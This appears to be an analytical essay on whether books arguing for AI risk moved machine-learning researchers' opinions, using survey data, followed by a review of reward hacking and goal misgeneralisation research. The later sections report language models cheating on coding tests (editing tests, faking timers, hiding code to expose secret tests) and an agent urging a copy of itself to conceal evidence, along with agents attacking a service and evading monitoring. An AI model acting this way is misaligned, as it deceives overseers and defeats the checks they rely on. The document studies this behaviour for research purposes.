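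*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey at Harvard that tested a much blunter argument. The audience heard Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discuss objections to it. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about that book, many may not have been academics, and there was no comparison group. Of these four studies, only Field's tested AI experts using random assignment.

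### Do milder arguments win only milder agreement?

Some people concerned about AI safety were uneasy about the pilot's results. Cotra and Carlsmith, who were probably the most direct about existential risk, came last. Steinhardt came first with posts that made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment. An article unrelated to AI risk could have won by the pilot's measures. Perhaps the readers disliked the claim itself, in which case a more technical presentation succeeds only by leaving most of it out. A researcher could then enjoy Steinhardt's posts and agree with them entirely without doing anything differently.

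Field's results show that people can hold the milder belief without the stronger one. Before the reading, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But an advocate who saw only the first figure would think participants were already persuaded.

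Milder agreement could even increase the danger. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers use "alignment" for three different aims: making systems do their tasks reliably, preventing harm to society, and preventing AI from taking over. Work towards one aim can set back another. For example, a language model that makes up fewer facts is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, but people worried about a takeover may object to making it more competent, because that could help a model with bad goals deceive its supervisors. A researcher who agrees that alignment matters and works on making models more reliable might therefore add to the danger that the advocate had in mind.

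Gates's talk discussed existential risk openly and still came second, so researchers don't like only material that avoids the subject. Gates could answer the objections that researchers had made in the interviews, which may have mattered more than how alarming the conclusion was.

The milder claims are also worth making for their own sake if true. Systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody fully understands what happens inside them. Hobbhahn learned a lot from academics who studied these problems but had no interest in extinction risk. He also argues that researchers help AI safety even if they only consider it a reasonable subject, because they teach students, review papers and decide who gets funding.

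Milder agreement can also be a first step. A researcher who starts thinking about how AI systems change as they grow may be more open to the larger argument a few months later, or may work it out independently. Bengio had taken that step by 2019, but he didn't change his research until ChatGPT surprised him, and advocates can't count on a surprise like that.

When one commenter defended this gradual approach, another was alarmed that advocates might choose arguments because they persuade rather than because they are true, since the same methods would work for a false claim. The first replied that sceptics were welcome to use the approach on him, starting with points that made sense to him and giving him time to think. The approach is fair as long as the writer eventually states the stronger claim and argues for it, as Russell does throughout *Human Compatible*. Christian is more open to the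 criticism because he mostly leaves that step to his readers.

High ratings for milder arguments don't show agreement about existential risk, as people who worry about such arguments rightly say. It is less clear whether milder arguments lead to stronger agreement later, because nobody seems to have followed the readers of a piece like Steinhardt's long enough to find out. Gates's interviewees are the nearest substitute, but they had heard the strong version of the argument from the start.

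## How researchers' opinions have moved since 2016

AI Impacts, the research group that wrote up Etzioni's poll, surveyed machine learning researchers who had published at leading conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, it asked the same questions about a short passage by Russell. Both books and ChatGPT came out between the first and last surveys. No other survey has tracked opinion on the technical argument for so long, but AI Impacts didn't ask what the researchers had read.

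AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces a passage from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a 2014 essay that Gates and Field also used. In the passage, Russell sets aside "spooky emergent consciousness" and makes his usual points about misspecified objectives, self-preservation and neglected variables. He ends with the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

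Respondents didn't need to know Russell's work, because they read his argument, with his name on it, in the survey itself. The passage doesn't mention extinction. It also combines reward misspecification with instrumental goals, so someone who called the problem important may have accepted only the first.

### The answers on Russell's argument

AI Impacts first asked whether the argument "points at an important problem". The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the later ones from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

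| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

In 2016, three years before *Human Compatible*, 70% of respondents already considered the problem Russell describes at least moderately important. This is some evidence against the view that academics generally rejected AI risk until someone explained it in technical language. Brooks, Ng and Etzioni were prominent skeptics, but few researchers who published at these conferences would have denied that the problem was real.

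They were much less willing to work on it. AI Impacts also asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |

In 2016, 63% of respondents thought working on Russell's problem was less valuable than working on other problems, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. The majority's view was close to that of Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2022, the share who thought the work was more valuable had risen to 27%. The share who considered the problem harder than other problems in AI also rose, from a third in 2016 to 57% in both 2022 and 2023.

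The same surveys included an argument much closer to Bostrom's, that once AI systems do nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The share of respondents who thought this argument was probably correct was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. Support for Russell's argument grew while support for one of the main premises of *Superintelligence* barely changed. People who favour the technical framing would expect this, but the framing may not be the cause, because the two passages also make different claims.

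### Who answered, and could the change be chance?

| Survey | Authors from | When | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | May–June | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | June–August | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Those two and four other venues | October | 2,778 | 15% |

AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions, so not everyone saw Russell's passage. In 2023, 1,322 people answered the question about its importance. The published summaries don't say how many answered it in 2016 or 2022, so a significance test has to use a similar question, on whether society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025) that 49% of 167 people wanted this in 2016 and 68% of 263 in 2022.

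If opinion hadn't really changed, the best estimate of support in both years would be the combined figure of 61%. The difference between two random samples of these sizes would then have a standard error of

√(0.61 × 0.39 × (1/167 + 1/263)) ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8 percentage points. The actual difference of 19 points is 3.9 times as large, and chance would produce a gap that big only about once in 10,000 tries.

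The share who called Russell's problem "very important" or "among the most important" also rose from 39% to 58%. That rise would be statistically significant at the 5% level with as few as 55 respondents in each year. The real numbers were probably much higher, because almost the same number of people answered the two questions in 2023.

A low response rate is a bigger worry than chance. If people who care about AI risk became more likely to reply, support would seem to rise even if nobody's opinion had changed. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the survey only vaguely in its invitations, and in 2023 it also paid participants $50. Only about 10% of that year's respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample.

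Senior researchers were less likely to respond in 2023. Those with more than 1,000 citations took part at about 69% of the normal rate, but this probably didn't distort the results much. Grace and colleagues found that 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field. Hobbhahn had found professors the most dismissive people he spoke to, and he may be partly right, but the gap in the survey is small.

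The surveys are also a reasonable guide to what academics think. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia, and in 2023 the median estimate of extinction risk was the same among academics and people in industry.

### Agreement depends on the question

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, 54% called Russell's problem at least very important. But 11% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, and 44% said "to a large extent". The first result alone therefore doesn't show that most of these researchers now fear a catastrophe. Perhaps many thought that Russell had identified a real problem but that most other people were worried for bad reasons.

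A year earlier, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues had surveyed researchers who work on language. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Only 327 people took part, about 5% of those the survey was meant to represent. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with AI Impacts' survey from the same summer, in which 82% of respondents considered Russell's problem at least moderately important. It is much easier to agree that a badly specified objective is a problem than that it could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people.

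In 2023, the research firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". This is the only poll here limited to professors. Of those asked, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were pessimistic, though an optimist can still think that Russell's problem needs work.

Researchers also ranked alignment below more familiar problems. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a late 2019 survey that asked conference authors how important it was to manage various AI issues carefully over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Bias in criminal justice came first out of 13 issues, with an average of 2.59. Making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" came tenth, with 2.35. The American public rated alignment higher than the researchers did. These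 researchers already cared about bias in criminal justice, the subject of Christian's COMPAS chapter, a year before his book appeared, so his first few chapters would have met little resistance. It was harder to get such readers to care as much about the problems in his later chapters.

How familiar researchers appear to be with AI safety also depends on the wording of the question. Only about 3% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents said they were not at all familiar with it, but the survey described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which covers a lot of ordinary engineering. Field's 2025 survey asked about instrumental convergence, and most participants had either never heard of it or knew only the name. The second numbered point in Russell's passage relies on that idea, so some of the people who rated his argument in AI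 Impacts' surveys had probably never come across half of it before.

There is little sign that more researchers have studied the subject closely. In 2016, 8% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when machines would surpass people at every task. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, 7.6% said so.

### Do the dates fit the books or ChatGPT?

The timing of the surveys gives a rough test of the rival explanations. The next table adds Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey to the other three. "Human-level AI" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

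| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want safety research prioritised more | 49% | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

The 2019 column isn't strictly comparable with the others because *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used a less demanding definition of human-level AI and combined the forecasts differently.

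The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not cause the rise in concern it measured since 2016. Bengio said that using ChatGPT changed his priorities, but the average respondent had already become more concerned by then.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers tried ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. Surprisingly, researchers' concern fell, even though they now expected human-level AI 13 years sooner. The share who rated Russell's problem at least very important slipped from 58% to 54%, and the share who rated it among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome dropped from 14% to 9%, its 2016 level.

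The nearness explanation doesn't fit the earlier period well either. Opinion on Russell's problem changed most between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date of human-level AI moved by only a year. Human-level AI did get closer because six years had passed, and researchers had seen impressive progress on particular tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to write a best-selling novel by 2059, but in 2019 they expected it by 2034, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may be the reason. Such progress could have made Russell's argument more convincing without changing their forecasts for human-level AI.

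One result does fit the nearness explanation. The share of researchers who thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems kept falling after ChatGPT, from 40% to 30%. This opinion is the most likely to depend on timing, since people who think it is too early to work on a problem should object less as the problem gets closer. Bengio and Hinton may have reacted unusually strongly, or their colleagues may have changed their minds about when to start work but not about how bad the outcome could be.

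The timing also gives little support to the idea that the books changed researchers' minds. Zhang and colleagues ran their survey from 16 September to 13 October 2019. *Human Compatible* came out in October, so more than half the survey period fell before publication, and few respondents could have finished the book before the survey closed. Yet 68% of them already wanted safety research to have higher priority, the same share as in 2022. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the whole rise on this question happened before almost anyone could have read Russell's book, let alone Christian's.

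But Zhang and colleagues warn that they changed the definition of safety research. The 2016 definition covered minimising the risks of AI, and its examples included "long-term existential risks". The 2019 version was about making systems robust and trustworthy, which is harder to oppose. AI Impacts returned to the original wording in 2022 and still found 68% support, so the increase since 2016 is real, but some of it may have come after the 2019 survey. If the milder definition added ten points, for instance, support on the original wording would have been 58% in 2019, and about half the rise would have come after *Human Compatible*.

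A smaller complication is that, because of a technical error, some people in the 2019 survey received a corrected version in March 2020, five months after *Human Compatible* appeared. Zhang and colleagues mention this in their paper on forecasts, but the paper with the safety results gives only the autumn dates.

Neither paper reports any answers about Russell's passage. The change on that question could have happened at any time between June 2016 and August 2022, so both books could have contributed to it. So could new language models, the growing number of papers on safety, and years of news stories about algorithms that produced bad results.

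### Did researchers change their minds, or did the field change?

Overall opinion in a field can shift because new people join, even if no one changes their mind. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors in 2016. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271, who were a randomly chosen half of the authors at the same two conferences, so the pool had grown roughly fivefold.

Suppose that a fifth of the 2022 authors had also been publishing at these conferences in 2016, and that their views hadn't changed at all. 39% of them would still consider Russell's problem very important or more. If 63% of the newcomers did, the overall figure would be

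0.2 × 39% + 0.8 × 63% ≈ 58%

which is what AI Impacts found. The whole rise could thus have come from students who were still at school or university in 2016. Some of them may have read *Human Compatible* or used Russell and Norvig's textbook, so the books could deserve part of the credit. But in that case they would have shaped the opinions of newcomers, and the academics who dismissed Bostrom in 2014 might be as dismissive as ever.

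To find out, someone would have to ask the same people twice. AI Impacts set up a panel for this in 2022, inviting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to answer the same questions again. Grace and colleagues' 2025 paper includes no results from this panel, or from any survey after October 2023. The latest published data on trends are therefore more than three years old and predate the recent incidents with AI agents.

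Zhang and colleagues made a smaller comparison in 2019, with 49 people who had also taken part in 2016. As a group, these people gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second. The change wasn't statistically significant, and it doesn't suggest that established researchers were becoming more alarmed. The comparison covered their forecasts, not their opinion of Russell's argument.

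### Could a book have moved this many people?

The change is probably too large for *Human Compatible* or *The Alignment Problem* to account for all of it directly. In 2016, 61 of every 100 respondents rated Russell's problem below "very important". By 2022, 19 of those 61 would have had to raise their rating. If a book persuaded one in three of its readers in this group, 57 of the 61 would have had to read it. Yet fewer than half of the researchers Gates interviewed in early 2022 had heard of AI alignment.

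The books' indirect influence could also be large, but a survey can't separate it from the effects of everything else researchers heard in those years. Russell, for example, gave talks, wrote papers and appeared on podcasts throughout the period, and respondents who picked up his argument from any of these would look the same in the survey data as readers of his book.

AI Impacts could learn more by asking its panel which books they had read and when. If readers' answers had shifted more than other people's since 2016, that would be weak evidence that the books persuaded them, because people worried about AI are more likely to read such books. Assigning books at random would solve this problem, but it would be hard to get several hundred busy researchers to finish one.

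## Whether failures in recent AI systems fit the books' account

Russell and Christian argue from known failures of machine learning, so their arguments can become more or less convincing as the systems change. Bostrom's thought experiments don't depend on how current systems behave. If systems in 2026 fail in the same ways Russell and Christian described, a researcher who found *Human Compatible* far-fetched in 2019 has a reason to reconsider. If they fail differently, she might conclude that Russell was wrong about the danger, or only about where it comes from.

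### From written objectives to ratings

Most of the agents in the two books have an objective that somebody wrote down, such as points in a boat race or cups of coffee, as in Russell's standard model. Companies build language models such as ChatGPT and Claude differently. They first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Then they have it produce answers and adjust it so that highly rated answers become more likely. People supply some of the ratings, but in mathematics and programming a computer often can, for instance by checking whether the model's code passes a set of tests.

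When a model is trained on ratings, nobody has to write down what a good answer is, but the ratings can still be wrong. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of the nonprofit Palisade Research: "We reward them on the basis of what looks good to us." If a model cheats convincingly, it gets a good rating, which reinforces the cheating. Christian describes the same problem in his example of the simulated hand that learned to hover in front of the camera.

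*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions, whether written by a person or learned by a machine, often confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. Suppose a manager gives higher ratings to reports with many references, because references usually make a report more accurate. A model trained on those ratings could learn to add references that have nothing to do with the subject.

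Mathematical work also supports Russell's worry about what an objective leaves out. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They show that a designer usually can't make an unhackable reward just by leaving some terms out of the true one. The score in the earlier example with x and y is hackable, because raising it past the even split makes people worse off.

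The books' account fits failures that happen after training less well. The racing boat circled its lagoon because training had rewarded it for circling. A language model usually gets no reward while working for a customer, so if it cheats on a task it has never seen, the cause must be something it acquired in training. Researchers disagree about what that is.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner now opens his favourable review of *Human Compatible* with a warning that the review treats reward functions as specifying goals, a misconception that he says "can seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works".

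Turner had explained why in a 2022 essay. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. According to Turner, each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led up to it, and those are mostly about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to want it pressed. It might even avoid pressing the button itself, because doing so would gradually make it care about buttons and stop putting rubbish in bins. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

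If Turner is right, Russell was too quick to assume that a machine will pursue whatever objective its designers train it on. But Russell's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on that assumption. Turner's rubbish robot keeps its goals from changing, which is one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. In a footnote to the essay, Turner's colleague Quintin Pope says the robot would probably want to control the button so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values. A robot that did this would be about as hard to correct as Russell's coffee robot.

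Other people questioned how widely the criticism applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers reward the real target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. Turner's essay was mainly about one family of methods, and he accepted that other methods might produce a machine that seeks reward for its own sake.

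Turner later found a mistake in his argument. He had assumed that a machine would have learned nothing about reward early in its training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward before anyone starts rating its answers. In a follow-up, he says he now thinks reward-seeking machines are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

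Turner also complains that people use "reward hacking" for two things. A model might pass a programming test by copying the expected answers into its code, or it might tamper with the mechanism that gives out the reward. He says that almost everything researchers have observed is of the first kind. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers gradually led Claude towards altering its own reward function, and by his account it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The line between the two isn't always clear, though, since a model that changes the clock used to time its program is tampering with something very close to the score.

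### A wrong goal from a correct reward

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Rohin Shah had raised this possibility in his summary of Russell's book. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which is what the designers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

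*CoinRun* (2023) indicates how little the agent had learned about coins. Researchers trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels. With the coin in a random place, a baseline agent collected it 55.5% of the time, since a character crossing the level often runs into it by accident. The trained agent collected it 59.1% of the time, and the paper suggests that the extra 3.6 percentage points may have come from dying or getting stuck less often.

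In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its rewards in training had been consistent with both "find lines" and "find yellow things", so it couldn't have learned from them which goal was right. A third agent earned points for opening chests and needed keys to do so. When keys became plentiful, it treated getting them as a goal in itself rather than an instrumental one, and collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

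Russell's diagnosis of a badly chosen objective doesn't cover these cases. His proposed machine might have the same trouble, because someone would have to train it to satisfy human preferences, and it could learn to pursue something that merely correlated with them in training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But the designers have to think of moving the coin, and it is much less obvious what to vary when training a system that writes software or advises a government.

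These experiments should be easy for sceptical researchers to accept. The failures have much the same cause as those of the animal classifier that relied on blurred backgrounds. But the CoinRun agent could still cross its environment safely, and Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable system with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one.

### When language models get a chance to cheat

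Some of the clearest measurements come from tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one problem, the right answer is 2 but the altered test accepts only 3. Any program that passes the altered tests therefore breaks the instructions. The researchers told the models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

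OpenAI's GPT-5, the best programmer in the study, still cheated on 76% of the realistic software tasks that had one altered test, and on 54% of those with tests that contradicted each other. On simpler problems with one altered test, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests. Others created a value that counts as equal to everything, or counted how often a function had run and changed its answer accordingly. Zhong and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that models such as OpenAI's o3 had replaced the function that measures time to fool the scoring program.

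A year later, cheating made one of METR's own measurements almost useless. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

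Two later tests cover more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety built CheatBench by leaving bait, such as somebody else's solution, where a model would find it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) gives the first results, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives later ones. The security company Gray Swan measured cheating in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rate Gray Swan found, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the highest.

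| Test | Lowest cheating rate | Highest cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| CheatBench, first results | 48.2% (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5% (xAI's Grok 4.6) |
| CheatBench, later results | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench but 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios. CheatBench doesn't explicitly forbid models to use the bait, so some of what it counts as cheating is debatable. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 used the bait in 5% of certain game tasks but in all the knowledge-work scenarios, such as writing a report, where an office worker who found a colleague's finished report might sensibly use it.

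Even so, these rates are too high to dismiss as occasional accidents. An agent with 100 such opportunities a day would cheat about once a day at a rate of 0.8% and about four times at 4.1%.

### Better models don't always cheat more

Some of Christian's examples suggest that a bad objective does more harm in a more capable system, but recent evidence on this is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on realistic software tasks, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming test, found a downward trend in cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20% for Mythos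 Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem differently, by giving coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. In a database task, a visible test might check sorting alone, while a hidden one might check sorting together with several other operations. The difference between an agent's pass rates on the two kinds of test is its "reward hacking gap". Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller, though never zero. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the program.

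A gap like this isn't always reward hacking, because an honest programmer could also write features that fail to work together. Stronger models may have smaller gaps simply because they are better programmers. But one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is hard to see as an honest attempt.

More capable models can find more loopholes, but training seems to have a large effect on whether they use them. This partly fits Yann LeCun's prediction that engineers would notice bad behaviour and correct it. It also challenges anyone who learned from the books to expect behaviour to get steadily worse as systems become more capable.

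The improvement may be smaller than it looks. *EvilGenie* couldn't rule out that cheating had only moved to harder problems. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR's concern is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it is easier to investigate, because researchers can compare what a model does with its written reasoning and with records of its use inside the company.

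### Knowing what people meant

The recent evidence is most useful against the objection that an intelligent system would understand what people meant, because it shows that a model can understand a request and still not carry it out. Mitchell was right to expect more common sense from a capable machine than Russell's climate machine shows, and language models are very good at understanding requests.

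Infobae describes a Claude Opus model that, after failing seven times to design a protein, found a file of another agent's designs. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them because that would be wrong, and its next action was to open the file. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the contradictory software tasks despite clear instructions about what to do with a faulty test. When the researchers gave it a simple way to stop and ask for human help, that rate fell to 9%, so it could evidently tell in most cases that something was wrong with the task. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

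Russell replied to Rodney Brooks that a machine might identify its behavior as wrong and continue anyway. This seemed theoretical in 2019, but it is now a fairly common fault in commercial software.

The objection still has some merit, because explaining what people want often works. On simpler problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. More careful explanation would not change the coffee robot's behaviour, since its objective is fixed. Models also don't always seem to recognise that they have done something wrong. NDTV reports that every model the UK government's AI Security Institute tested for cheating attempted it. They often admitted this when asked, but more than half the time they didn't acknowledge that it was wrong.

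None of these cases offers much evidence for the later steps of Russell's argument. Cheating on a programming test doesn't require a machine to outplan humanity or resist being switched off, and Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview found no sign of unexpected coherent goals. In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how they were scored. That motive is not quite the desire for reward that Turner doubted, but it can evidently lead to serious harm without malice.

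### Has the evidence changed anyone's mind?

Findings of failures in recent AI systems give researchers who dismissed the books a better reason to reconsider than they had in 2019, but few have said that these findings persuaded them. Scott Aaronson comes closest, but such findings were only one of his reasons for endorsing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Much of the academic research on these failures comes from people who were already worried about AI. David Krueger, a former student of Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote both the CoinRun paper and the paper that formally defined reward hacking. The CoinRun paper appeared at ICML, one of the field's leading conferences, and cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the danger of systems that escape human control. The reviewers were evidently willing to accept a paper that cited Bostrom when it came with experiments, though this doesn't show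 that they agreed with him.

Turner completed a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory while still believing that trained agents try to maximise reward. He now thinks that he and many textbooks were wrong about this, but he remains concerned about alignment. Someone can therefore reject a central part of the books' technical account and still take the risk seriously.

Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, told IT Brew that recent incidents and the public discussion of catastrophe had "certainly made things feel more urgent". He now prefers practical measurements to longer-term scientific work. He said that safety researchers had for a while discussed models that learn to evade monitoring, but that the problem was "mainly theoretical until recently". Mazeika already worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the evidence changed his priorities but did not bring him into the field.
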